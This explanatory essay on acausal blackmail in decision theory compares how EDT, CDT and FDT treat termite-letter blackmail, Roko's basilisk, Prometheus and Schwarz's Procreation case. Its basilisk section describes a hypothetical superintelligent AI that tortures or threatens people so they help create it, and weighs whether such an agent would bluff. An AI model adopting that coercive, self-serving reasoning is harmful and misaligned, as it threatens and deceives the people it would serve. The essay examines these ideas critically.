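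In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) consider the case fatal to EDT. If p is the probability of termites, they put the expected loss from paying at p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, and from refusing at p × $1,000,000. This slightly overstates the cost of paying, because with a perfect predictor a payer who has termites never gets the letter. Her expected loss is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. Refusing is still better unless she is certain to have termites. As Levinstein and Soares observe, willingness to pay affects only the circumstances in which the letter comes.

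CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has termites and has received the letter. The CDT agent thinks she would still have received it and would have lost another $1,000, which requires imagining that a perfect predictor was wrong about her. The FDT agent thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, but she would still have had termites.

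Some people accept that refusing is the better plan but think the agent should pay once she has the letter. An anonymous correspondent puts this to Soares in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a discussion published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. Soares replies by considering four possible worlds, in which she does or doesn't get the letter and does or doesn't have termites. A refuser gets the letter exactly when she has termites, and a payer gets it exactly when she doesn't. Her choice therefore determines which two worlds are possible, but the chance of termites is the same either way. Her $1,000 buys only a guarantee that the letter won't come if her house has termites, and Soares thinks this is worth nothing to her even when she is holding the letter.

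This is a stronger case for refusing than the one in Mechanical Blackmail, where a small rate of error could make paying the better policy. Here a mistaken letter does a refuser no harm, so refusing is the better policy at any level of accuracy. But whether an EDT agent pays does depend on accuracy. Soares says that the termite problem still works with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, and probably even 51 per cent if the damage is large enough compared with the price. This is true, for instance, if termites have a 10 per cent chance and the predictor is right 51 per cent of the time. Given the letter, the chance of termites is then about 10.4 per cent if the agent refuses and 9.6 per cent if she pays. That difference is worth about $7,200 to her, so under EDT she pays the $1,000. In the stock market version, the scandal is so unlikely and the price so high that an EDT agent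 pays only if the researcher is at least 99.8 per cent accurate.

### Managing the news

The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT in 1981 of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". He meant that an EDT agent acts to get good evidence about things she can't change. His example was Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) consider this a poor example in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. FDT also recommends taking one box, but not because it would be good news, so one-boxing needn't be a way of managing the news. Paying in XOR blackmail is harder to defend, since neither CDT nor FDT recommends it.

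Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but they also offer a case that needs no unusual predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him later if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he sees a coloured light in each of two rounds, and his captors erase his memory of the first round before the second. The light is red with 90 per cent probability if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. He is certain he will make the same choice each time.

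If John sees red and doesn't pay, he is 90 per cent sure that he will be tortured. If he pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he paid in the first, so red is weaker evidence of torture. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though the coin has already landed and the money goes towards making the warning less informative. People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and they are a dollar or two poorer. Evidentialists often defend one-boxing by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer, and Isaacs and Levinstein use the same argument against them.

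The calculation depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. On a minority view, he learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once. Paying then doesn't lower his probability of torture, so under EDT he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by making one light bright and the other dim, in an order decided by a second coin, so that John never has the same experience twice. On every major view, his probability of torture is then about 87 per cent if he pays and 90 per cent if he doesn't.

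### How an evidentialist can reply

An evidentialist might first appeal to self-knowledge, which lets some versions of EDT recommend smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that self-knowledge doesn't help here. An agent who knows she will pay can infer from the letter that she has no termites, but she still pays, because refusing would mean that she had them.

Their answer assumes that the predictor is never wrong about the act itself. Suppose instead that the predictor only reads the agent's inclinations, and would be wrong if the agent acted against them. An agent who knows she is inclined to pay can then infer from the letter that her house is sound, and refusing gives her no reason to doubt that. EDT would then seem to let her refuse. But the same reasoning would lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so an evidentialist who relies on it loses one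 of EDT's main attractions.

*Egan and Agents* proposes a modified EDT that has a similar drawback. The agent looks for something she cares about that is correlated with her act but not caused by it, holds it fixed, and checks what she should do. Termites fit this description. Paying leaves her $1,000 worse off whether or not she has them, so the test shows that paying is a mistake. The test also counts against one-boxing, and the modified theory looks very much like CDT.

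In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, Treutlein (2017) gives a reply that stays closer to evidential reasoning. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent reading the letter can't tell whether she is real or simulated. She therefore has to reason more impartially, as if she didn't yet know where she was in the scenario.

Whether this is enough to make her refuse depends on the question that arose about John's lights. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation in which the agent reads the letter, and the agent cares only about what happens to the real house. On the minority view, reading the letter gives her no evidence about termites, because someone reads it whether or not she has them, so EDT recommends refusing. But suppose she instead gives each possible world more weight the more often she reads the letter in it. With a prior probability of 10 per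 cent, termites then have a probability of about 5 per cent if she pays and 18 per cent if she refuses, so EDT still recommends paying the $1,000. Treutlein's reply, like the similar reply to Schwarz, also fails if the predictor doesn't simulate her at all.

Probably the best reply is to apply evidential reasoning to policies instead of acts. Before any message arrives, the agent asks which policy would be the best news. In the stock market case, its expected loss is $0.6 million if it learns that it is a refuser and $100.2 million if it learns that it is a payer. It therefore chooses to refuse, and still refuses when the message comes. Meacham's theory of binding, which Isaacs and Levinstein call cohesive decision theory, also implies refusing if the agent evaluates each strategy by supposing evidentially that it follows that strategy. John would also keep his dollar, because before he sees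 any light, the chance of torture is 50 per cent under either policy.

This reply does change the theory, because an ordinary EDT agent pays if it reads the message uncommitted, even though it would have given up to $99.6 million beforehand to commit itself to refusing. But choosing policies doesn't remove every way of managing the news. Suppose that, for some unrelated reason, termites infest 10.2 per cent of homes whose owners would refuse such letters and 10 per cent of those whose owners would pay. If an owner has no other evidence about her own home, refusing has an expected loss of $102,000 and paying one of $100,900. Evidential policy selection therefore recommends paying, although refusing doesn't attract termites. So it doesn't protect the agent from every misleading statistic, but it does protect her from the letter itself, because a sender can't easily create a correlation like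 this by choosing whom to write to.

A comment on *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem*, the LessWrong version of Treutlein's post, rejects the whole charge, arguing that blackmail is essentially a violent attack and that losing to an attacker who targets a theory's followers doesn't show that the theory is bad. It adds that many people who give in to real blackmail, such as ransomware, think they were right to do so. But the termite predictor responds only to what she expects people to do, whichever theory they follow, so the problem is fair by the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to Newcomb's problem. The predictor also has no power over the termites, unlike a ransomware attacker, who can unlock the victim's files.

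### Whether this is blackmail at all

In the LessWrong entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. A comparison with the default, in which the predictor does nothing, supports him. The homeowner would then face the same risk of termites and keep her $1,000. She can get this outcome by refusing, which a victim of blackmail cannot do. The demand isn't a trade either, since paying gets her nothing, and is more like a confidence trick that uses only true statements.

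Refusers may even benefit. The predictor might write to a few refusers who do have termites, perhaps to convince EDT agents that her letters are reliable. As Yudkowsky notes, these refusers get a valuable warning for free.

Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, the sender makes no threat, so she doesn't need to convince anyone that she would carry one out. If she predicts that someone will pay and they refuse, she loses only the postage and some of her reputation for accuracy. She can exploit an EDT agent even though she controls only which letters the agent receives.

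EDT has this weakness even when there is no sender. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she would then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had struck her. An EDT agent with this belief therefore takes the $1, which makes the belief true. CDT and FDT agents take the $100.

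A small change to the termite case would give policy-based agents a reason to pay as well. Suppose the predictor put termites into the houses of people she expected to refuse, whether or not this was profitable. The infestation would then depend on the owner's decision procedure, just as the colony's fate does in the monument case. An FDT agent would pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. A CDT agent would still refuse, just as it would refuse to build the monument.

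## Roko's basilisk: a future agent that punishes those who did not help create it

The best-known acausal blackmailer is a future artificial agent that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't do all they could to create it. A LessWrong user called Roko described it on 23 July 2010, in a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Other users named it Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because his argument implies that merely hearing about the agent puts people at risk.

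The researcher with the virus makes her prediction first, and if she expects a refusal she does nothing. Roko's agent doesn't exist until its victims have chosen whether to help, and it then has to decide whether to use any resources to punish those who didn't.

### Roko's argument and what he wanted it to show

Roko was writing about donors to the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They hoped to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, by helping to bring about a safe superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky had proposed giving such an AI the goal of carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly an idealised version of everyone's combined preferences. Roko's argument about what this AI might do runs as follows:

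1. People eventually build a superintelligent agent that pursues CEV. It reasons as a utilitarian, so it will harm a few people if this helps many more.
2. The agent can prevent a great many deaths, so by its own standards it is better if it comes into existence sooner and more surely.
3. Donations made before it exists help to bring this about.
4. Some potential donors can foresee how such an agent would reason. If they foresaw that it would punish them for giving too little, they would give more.
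5. The agent follows a decision theory under which their foresight gives it a reason to punish, even though it can act only after they have made their choices.
6. The agent may therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks but gave less than their whole disposable income.

People who had thought about this argument would be in the most danger, because they had the best chance of predicting the agent. Roko imagined a future that was delightful for people who had ignored the subject and hellish for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked on it. He called this unjust but thought a utilitarian would accept it.

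Roko meant the argument as a reason not to build the agent. When a commenter said that threats of torture would make people storm the institute instead of giving it money, Roko agreed and said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted designers to replace CEV with a goal that would rule out such punishments. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, complains that many later accounts describe the argument as an appeal for donations. Their writers confuse the claim that such an agent would punish people who didn't help with the conclusion that people ought to help. Someone who accepts the claim can just as well conclude, as Roko did, that nobody should build the agent.

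Roko also suggested a cheap way for worried donors to avoid punishment. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article from RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, a donor would buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving any winnings to AI research. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of a quantum multiverse, a version of the donor wins in one of them and donates the money. Roko thought this would count as keeping the donor's side of the bargain.

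The assumption that the agent is a ruthless utilitarian is easy to reject. Yudkowsky said that torture and threats are contrary to the human values CEV is supposed to capture. He put the chance that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero, and said he would have built a different design if he had expected one to do this. Bensinger said that the institute never endorsed punishing everyone who fell short of perfect altruism. A critic in the comments cited Yudkowsky's slogan "shut up and multiply", which means that people should add up harms and benefits even when the result is unpleasant. Bensinger replied that a rule for adding up harms doesn't show that blackmail would ever produce the best total.

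The argument can also be made without this assumption. Later writers on LessWrong have replaced Roko's benevolent agent with one that merely has goals it can achieve only if it exists. Such an agent has the same apparent reason to threaten the people who might create it.

### Alice and Bob

A simpler version of the problem has two agents. Alice acts first, and Bob comes into existence later and learns what she did. Bob does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that he will exist. He never sends her a message, but knowing what he would do seems enough to make her pay.

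Alice can reach this conclusion with an ordinary decision theory. Leaving the money would cause Bob to treat her well, so a CDT agent pays whenever the money matters less to her than the punishment. An EDT agent does the same. David Auerbach wrote in Slate in 2014 that the basilisk was no threat to anyone who didn't accept the theories behind it. This is wrong if it means CDT would protect a victim who really knew Bob's code. Only a victim who follows a policy-based theory might refuse.

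Bob, not Alice, needs an unusual decision theory, because he has to influence a decision that she made before he existed. If he follows CDT and finds that she left him nothing, he leaves her alone, because punishing her would use up resources and couldn't cause her to have paid. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. Yudkowsky considers this the most obvious obstacle to Roko's scheme.

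A policy-based Bob might be able to get around it. Alice predicts him by working through his code, so she is in effect running a copy of his decision procedure, which gives the same output as the original. The prisoner's dilemma shows why this could matter. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so CDT recommends defecting, even against an exact copy of oneself. But two copies always make the same choice, so a policy-based agent who knows she is playing against a copy compares $10 with $1 and cooperates.

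Bob can reason in a similar way about the copy of his procedure that Alice is using. Alice foresees the procedure's output, and pays only if it is to punish people who don't pay. Bob prefers that output to leaving them alone because it gets him the money.

To make this work, Bob has to stick to his policy even when he finds that Alice hasn't paid, like an agent who sees that both of Newcomb's boxes are full and still leaves the $1,000 behind. If he instead takes her failure to pay as given and asks what punishing her would achieve now, he won't punish her. So Bob needs to select policies, which Yudkowsky's original TDT didn't do, as well as recognise that Alice is running a copy of his procedure.

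This assumes that Alice will pay if she expects to be punished. If, like a Countess who always refuses, she would keep her money whatever she found in Bob's code, he would do better to leave her alone. Each one's best policy therefore depends on the other's. A critic in the comments on Bensinger's post argues that Bob might commit first even though he is born later. If Alice predicts that Bob would ignore any commitment she made to refuse, she has no reason to make one.

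### What Alice would have to know

Even if Bob has the right decision theory, he would rather have Alice believe his threat and then not punish anyone, so Alice has to know him well enough to tell whether he is bluffing. In his 2014 statement on Reddit, Yudkowsky compared such a bluff to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma after persuading the other player that you will cooperate.

We can make this more exact with a simple condition, which is not Yudkowsky's own. Let g be the value to Bob of Alice's payment, and k the cost to him of punishing her. Let a be the probability that she pays if he would really punish her for refusing, and b the probability that she pays if he is only bluffing. A policy of really punishing is worth a × g − (1 − a) × k to Bob, and bluffing is worth b × g. He should therefore really punish only if

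(a − b) × g > (1 − a) × k.

Suppose the payment is worth $1,000 to Bob, and punishing Alice would cost him $100. If she pays with probability 30 per cent when he means his threat and 20 per cent when he is bluffing, meaning it raises his expected payment by $100 and his expected cost of punishing her by $70, so he should mean it. If the first probability is only 25 per cent, meaning it raises his expected payment by $50 and his expected cost by $75, so he should bluff.

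If Alice can read Bob's code and pays only when he means his threat, then a is 1 and b is 0, and meaning it is always the better policy for Bob. But a person who has only read about the basilisk on a forum has no access to any future agent's code, and couldn't work through it if she did. Her guess about whether the agent would punish her is the same whether or not it would, so a equals b. The agent then gains nothing by carrying out its threat, even if she is frightened enough to help create it.

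Roko's argument requires a victim, and Yudkowsky claimed that nobody on Earth has the knowledge to become one. He allowed that two AI agents with very strong knowledge of each other might be able to overcome this obstacle. But he asked why a potential victim would try to acquire the knowledge, since doing so would only give the blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

Under this condition, the objection could fail if Bob loses almost nothing by punishing people, because he would then have a reason to do it even if a were only slightly greater than b. The objection is therefore most secure if human guesses about future agents don't depend at all on what those agents would really do. It is plausible that present-day humans know too little for their guesses to depend on this, but nobody has proved it.

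Better knowledge might not help Bob anyway. Someone who discovered that he really would punish people might try to prevent his creation, in which case a would be less than b. Roko reacted this way to the mere possibility. Bensinger similarly says that rational agents have an incentive to punish attempts at blackmail, so threatening people could make an agent less likely to be created.

Commenters on Bensinger's post raised two objections to the idea that Bob would bluff. One said that a superintelligence couldn't fool people into believing its threats if those people also knew the threats were empty. Bensinger answered that Bob can't fool anyone until he exists, and that Alice has to decide before then, using only her own crude model of him. Another commenter said that an agent that bluffs is like one that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whereas Roko's argument assumes an agent that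 takes one. Bensinger replied that a one-boxer takes one box because Newcomb's predictor can't be fooled, and that the same agent could consistently prefer to deceive someone who can be fooled.

### Refusing blackmail while accepting trades

In his first reply to Roko, in July 2010, Yudkowsky said there is an "obvious equilibrium" in which agents accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. This relies on the argument that a blackmailer has no reason to threaten an agent it expects to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares later applied the same argument to Mechanical Blackmail. He admitted in the 2010 reply that he couldn't yet prove the equilibrium formally. Until someone could, he wanted people to avoid thinking about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give those blackmailers a motive.

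Refusing threats and avoiding the subject are separate defences. If Alice were certain to refuse, she could study Bob's code without giving him any reason to punish her. Avoiding the subject helps only someone who might give in. Humans may well need to avoid it, since they can't reliably commit to refusing in advance. Bensinger notes that people sometimes give in to ordinary blackmail and sometimes resist it, and would presumably do the same here. He thinks Roko needed either a principle that makes refusing irrational or a human weakness that makes giving in inevitable to show that the basilisk was dangerous, and that Roko gave no good argument for either.

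It is still unclear what an ideally rational Alice would do. According to Bensinger, a theory that lets Bob commit to carrying out threats should also let Alice commit to ignoring them, though he notes that this "should" is normative. Some policy-based theories may allow their followers to blackmail one another and others may not, and nobody has formally shown which do. UDT, the version that selects policies, has no complete formal statement that could settle the question.

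Soares and Fallenstein's cases don't settle whether a donor should refuse Roko's agent either, because their blackmailer leaves alone any agent it predicts will refuse. Roko's agent might not predict people individually. It could adopt a single rule for everyone who knew about existential risks, based on how such people generally respond. One donor's refusal would then have almost no effect on whether the agent adopted a rule of punishing people who refused, so donating would be the better policy for her if the punishment was worse than the donation. Refusing could still be better if her decision was closely correlated with those of many other donors, because they would in effect be refusing together.

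To follow a rule of accepting trades and refusing blackmail, Alice must also be able to tell them apart. If Bob by default takes no interest in what people did before he existed, a threat to punish them is blackmail and an offer to reward them is a trade. One commenter on Bensinger's post expects that a future AI might give people who helped to make the world safer a universal income of $2 million instead of $1 million, but wouldn't punish anyone. He compares the extra income to a pension for the family of a soldier who died in a war.

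Yudkowsky's rule permits people to accept that offer, but most of the objections to Bob's threat apply to it too. Giving the reward would use some of the AI's resources and couldn't change what anyone had already done, so a CDT agent wouldn't give it. An agent with another decision theory would still prefer that people expect the reward without it having to give one. The main difference is that nobody has a reason to discourage the offer.

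### The worry about variants, and the ban

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, and critics have often taken this as evidence that he believed the argument. He later explained that he had thought Roko's scenario was obviously wrong, but feared that some unknown variant might work. His general policy was that people shouldn't spread ideas that can't benefit anyone and might harm those who learn of them, so he could object to the post without finding its argument plausible.

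The variants also explain why he was reluctant to give a full refutation. Even when he set out the obstacle about knowledge in 2014, he worried that describing it might help someone find a way round it. He also said there were other obstacles he wouldn't discuss. His position is therefore hard to assess, because readers can't examine the arguments he has withheld.

Bensinger lists two further reasons for the ban: Yudkowsky didn't want more people to have nightmares, and he was outraged that Roko had published something Roko himself thought would put readers at risk. Commenters disagreed about how much the worry about variants contributed to the ban. Bensinger would be greatly surprised if Yudkowsky thought there was even a 5 per cent chance that a quick fix would make the argument work on humans. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky thought there was about a 10 per cent chance that some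 version would work. These estimates of Yudkowsky's beliefs are for slightly different claims.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in his reply and announced that he was banning the post. Beth Singler dates the reply to 24 July 2010 in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and all its discussion within four hours. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

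The ban drew far more attention to the idea than the post had. Other websites reported that LessWrong's users believed in the basilisk, and the users, most of whom had rejected it, couldn't explain why on their own site. Deleting the discussion also removed many of the counterarguments. According to RationalWiki, distressed readers began emailing its editors for help because LessWrong refused to discuss the subject.

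One of Bensinger's critics argues that LessWrong should have discussed the argument openly, since it was then the main forum for people concerned with the safety of AI designs. Bensinger agrees that the ban was a mistake but rejects this reason. He says that if the basilisk was a real danger, people should have discussed it in private first, and if it wasn't, the argument was too bad to be important. This overlooks people who were frightened by a bad argument and would have been helped by a good reply. Yudkowsky later called the deletion "a huge mistake".

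### Reports of distress

Roko said in his post that one person at the Singularity Institute, who asked to remain anonymous, had terrible nightmares from worrying about this kind of punishment. Yudkowsky quoted the passage in his reply, and some readers have since mistaken it for his own report. In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky said that the post had psychologically harmed "at least some readers", but he gave no details. A few months later, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of the ideas that led him to the basilisk.

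There is little evidence about how common such distress has been. A 2016 survey asked LessWrong users and former users whether they had ever felt anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8 per cent) said yes, 189 (11.8 per cent) said yes, but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 said no. People chose whether to take part, so these percentages may not be typical even of LessWrong's readers, and the question didn't separate passing unease from serious distress.

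In 2025, the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger formerly part of the LessWrong community, was preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted her as writing that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. This almost reverses Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for not trying hard enough. The article also reported that killings linked to people around LaSota seemed to have less to do with ideology than with revenge and mental health problems. Her words don't show that her fear caused anything she or anyone else did later.

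A LessWrong moderator has described a common type of first post in which a new user seems very anxious and asks confused questions about acausal extortion. The moderator often doesn't approve these posts. The moderator said some of these users are caught in a loop in which every reassurance leads to a new worry, and would do better to take a deep breath and step back than to keep reasoning about the problem. The user who received this advice admitted to being somewhat like that, but said knowing it didn't help and asked for concrete arguments.

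## Prometheus: a creator who makes only people predicted to obey

Roko's agent depends on its victims to bring it into existence. In other cases, the blackmailer creates the victim, and does so only if it predicts that she will obey. Such a creator never has to carry out a threat, because it never makes the people who would have disobeyed.

### Two boxes of $100

The LessWrong post *You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoreDB, 2011) describes a creator of this kind. Omega, a wise and trustworthy being, shows an agent two boxes that each contain $100. She may take both or only box B, and her choice affects only the money she gets. Omega then tells her that a god called Prometheus made her. Prometheus had many blueprints for human embryos, and he guessed how the person who grew from each would choose in this situation. He created the people he expected to take only box B and filed the other blueprints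 away. His guesses were very good but not perfect.

The agent's choice can't change whether she was created, so CDT recommends taking both boxes and leaving with $200. EDT recommends the same, because she already knows that she exists and her choice gives her no more evidence about it.

A policy-based agent has a reason to take one box and leave $100 behind, because an agent who would take both of Prometheus's boxes hardly ever exists. This is like the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent who would take both boxes hardly ever sees the million. Suppose Prometheus is right 99 per cent of the time about people of either kind, and let L be the value the agent puts on existing rather than never existing, apart from the money. The policy of taking one box is worth 0.99 × (L + $100), and the policy of taking both is worth 0.01 × (L + $200). If L is $1 million, taking one box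 is worth $990,099 and taking both is worth $10,002.

Someone who takes both of Newcomb's transparent boxes usually finds one of them empty and goes home with $1,000, but she can still wish she were a different sort of person. No one can have that wish when Prometheus rejects a blueprint, because the person it describes is never created. This difference becomes important later.

It is unclear whether Prometheus is a blackmailer. If he had done nothing, the agent would never have existed. If she prefers existing, even at a cost of $100, then compared with that default he has offered her a trade. The researcher with the virus left alone any agent who was expected to refuse, and that agent kept its money. Prometheus never creates the people he expects to refuse. If the predictions are accurate, the agent therefore has a reason to obey Prometheus, whereas the researcher's target had a reason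 to refuse.

### Self-mutilation or a million dollars

Giving up $100 in order to exist seems like a good trade. In a comment on the post, a user called ArisKatsaris proposed a harsher version, in which people choose between horrible self-mutilation and $1 million, and Prometheus creates only those he expects to choose the mutilation.

By the same arithmetic, obeying is still the better policy. Suppose that the agent values an ordinary life at $10 million compared with never existing, that the mutilation would lower that value by $9 million, and that Prometheus is right 99.99 per cent of the time. Obeying is then worth 0.9999 × $1 million, or $999,900, while taking the money is worth 0.0001 × $11 million, or $1,100. She would refuse if the mutilation made her life worse than never existing. But obeying is the better policy even if her life would be only slightly better than that, so a creator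 who predicts this well can demand nearly everything that makes her life worth having.

ArisKatsaris would take the money. He accepts that for every person like him there would be about 10,000 who chose mutilation, but says he learns nothing about himself from this. He already knows who he is and what he would choose, and his concern is for himself. He takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem because he doesn't know what is in the opaque box. Here he can't doubt that he exists, since he exists whenever he has a decision to make.

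He also replaced Prometheus with ordinary parents. In one example, a mother has a child only because she is 99.9 per cent certain that the child will support the Boston Celtics. In another, a couple has a child because they are equally certain he will become a jihadist. ArisKatsaris thinks that valuing his existence would be an insane reason for the child to comply. HonoreDB liked these examples and noted that the argument also suggests "a truly marvelous hack" for making an AI that wants to fulfil its creators' intentions. An AI that reasoned this way would have a motive to do whatever its makers expected when they decided to build it.

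Other commenters replied that ArisKatsaris's argument would lead him to take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, since he can't be uncertain about a million dollars he can see. They are right, but this shows only that the two cases must be decided the same way. Someone who finds the mutilation absurd could take that as a reason to give up one-boxing when the money is visible.

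Some defenders of FDT accept the conclusion. The blogger omnizoid proposed a similar case, in which an agent is very likely to create people who will cut off their own legs for no benefit. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn takes this to mean that a nearly perfect predictor creates only people it expects to do this, and that existing without legs is still better than not existing. He agrees that followers of FDT would cut off their legs, because the same decision procedure makes the choice twice, once in the person and once in the predictor's head while it considers whether to create her. If the procedure chooses to keep her legs, the predictor won't create her.

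Heighn also thinks that "What type of agent do I want to be?" and "What decision should I make?" are the same question, because the only way to do something is to be an agent who does it. Omnizoid denies this in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that it can be worth becoming an agent who will later act irrationally, but that this doesn't make the later act rational. Causal theorists say much the same about the blackmail cases.

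If Prometheus predicts by running a conscious simulation, the agent has a more ordinary reason to obey. She might be in the simulation, in which case taking the money might stop Prometheus from creating her outside it. A commenter who otherwise wouldn't obey Prometheus admitted that this could give many people a reason to obey. Heighn's argument applies more broadly because it requires only that the prediction depend on the agent's decision procedure.

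One commenter thought that people should collectively refuse to obey cruel creators, to deter them. If everyone who might be created would refuse, a creator who wanted obedient people would have no reason to create anyone. This would prevent the mutilations, but only because the potential victims would never exist, so it would help them only if their lives would not be worth living.

### Evolution and the smoking lesion

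HonoreDB used Prometheus to introduce a more disturbing argument, in which the creator is natural selection. The post calls it Azathoth, after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. People say a knife has a handle so that they can hold it without cutting themselves, as though its future use explained its design. HonoreDB claims that one-boxers should take such explanations literally. On this view, the million dollars is in the box because the agent will take only that box, and she exists because she will have many children.

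An agent who would obey Prometheus should then try to have as many descendants as possible, even if this sometimes means cheating, rape or murder. HonoreDB says only that she should weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else she values. HonoreDB ends the post by asking readers to refute the argument.

Most of them began with the fact that evolution makes no predictions about individuals. A woman exists because her ancestors had children, whether or not she has any herself. HonoreDB had expected the objection that evolution isn't a thinking being, and answered that a law of physics could fill Newcomb's boxes without changing what an agent should do. That seems right, since policy-based theories don't require another mind, but they do require something that depends on the agent's decision procedure. Unlike evolution, a predictor can meet this condition. Nate Soares explains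 in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* that a predictor may know far too little to reproduce a whole person but can still run the procedure she uses to solve a problem, if the problem is simple enough.

A commenter on HonoreDB's post compared Azathoth to the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The comparison works as follows:

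| Smoking lesion | Azathoth |
|---|---|
| the lesion | genes that incline people to act virtuously at the expense of having children |
| smoking | acting virtuously |
| cancer | a lower chance of having been born |

Having children doesn't change the genes a person was born with, just as refraining from smoking doesn't remove the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. An FDT agent smokes in that problem, so if the comparison is right, she can ignore Azathoth.

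A second commenter thought Azathoth was closer to Newcomb's problem. The lesion produces only an urge, and someone who feels it can still decide whether to act on it. But whether people pass on their genes depends on what they finally decide. Suppose a gene affects how people reason about having children. If the agent's reasoning leads her to have none, the same reasoning would have led her ancestors with the gene to have none, and she wouldn't exist.

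One critic replied that this is false, because her ancestors did have children, whatever the gene inclined them to do. A policy-based agent can't rely on this reply, since she also knows that Prometheus created her and doesn't treat that as settling the matter. A better reply is that her ancestors weren't using her decision procedure. None of them decided whether to have children by asking how the decision would affect their chance of having been born, so their choices don't depend on how she answers that question.

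Another commenter described a planet where the argument might work. Conditions there stay almost exactly the same for an unimaginable number of generations, and nobody can leave messages for their descendants. Each generation would have to think the problem through afresh, so natural selection could act on the reasoning itself. Someone else proposed satisfying evolved desires while using contraception, which evolution has had no time to adjust to. Someone replied that this isn't the least convenient possible world, and asked about an alien whose genes controlled its choices more tightly. But if the genes did this without anything having to work out how the alien would reason, the alien would still be in the smoker's position.

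The same distinction applies to Prometheus. If he only checks each blueprint for a gene that happens to correlate with taking one box, the gene is like the lesion in the Smoking Lesion problem, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. FDT recommends taking one box, as he wants, only if he works out how the grown person would decide. The post doesn't specify which he does.

### Schwarz's Procreation case

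In an objection separate from his $1 blackmail case, Schwarz describes an agent whose ancestor does use the same decision procedure. A man is wondering whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he values existing very highly, even if he is miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Under CDT, the man should stay childless, because his choice can't affect his father's. Under FDT, he should have children, even though this will make him miserable. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would probably not exist. Nobody is blackmailing him, but he still gives up his happiness for an existence he already has.

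Schwarz uses the case to show that FDT's recommendations depend on more than the effects of an agent's own character. An engineer designing someone to do well over a lifetime would count the benefits of being known to refuse blackmail, but she wouldn't give him a theory that made him miserable for the sake of a choice his father had already made.

A commenter on Schwarz's post argued in 2022 that the case is impossible. The son has a reason to procreate because his existence depends on what FDT recommends, but the father has this reason only if his own existence depended on it too. Otherwise, a father who followed FDT would have had no children. Schwarz replied that the son only has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and that this belief may be wrong. The case also seems coherent if every generation has the same belief. The first man in the family would be mistaken about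 his own father, but if he couldn't tell he was first, he would reason as his descendants do.

Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, objects that the comparison is unfair. Because the father follows FDT, a son who follows FDT can't do better than procreate, whereas a son who follows CDT can enjoy a childless life without putting his existence in doubt. Heighn says this punishes people for their theory rather than their choice, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as unfair. Omnizoid answered that FDT's followers could have followed CDT. Heighn pointed out that this wasn't an option, since the question was only whether to procreate. But the unfairness affects only the claim that CDT agents do better. Schwarz can drop that claim and still think it foolish to choose misery for the sake of a birth that has already happened.

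To make the comparison fair, Heighn proposes a variant called Procreation*, in which the father follows the same theory as the son. FDT agents then have children and live miserably, while CDT agents don't have children and almost certainly don't exist. Heighn counts this as a win for FDT.

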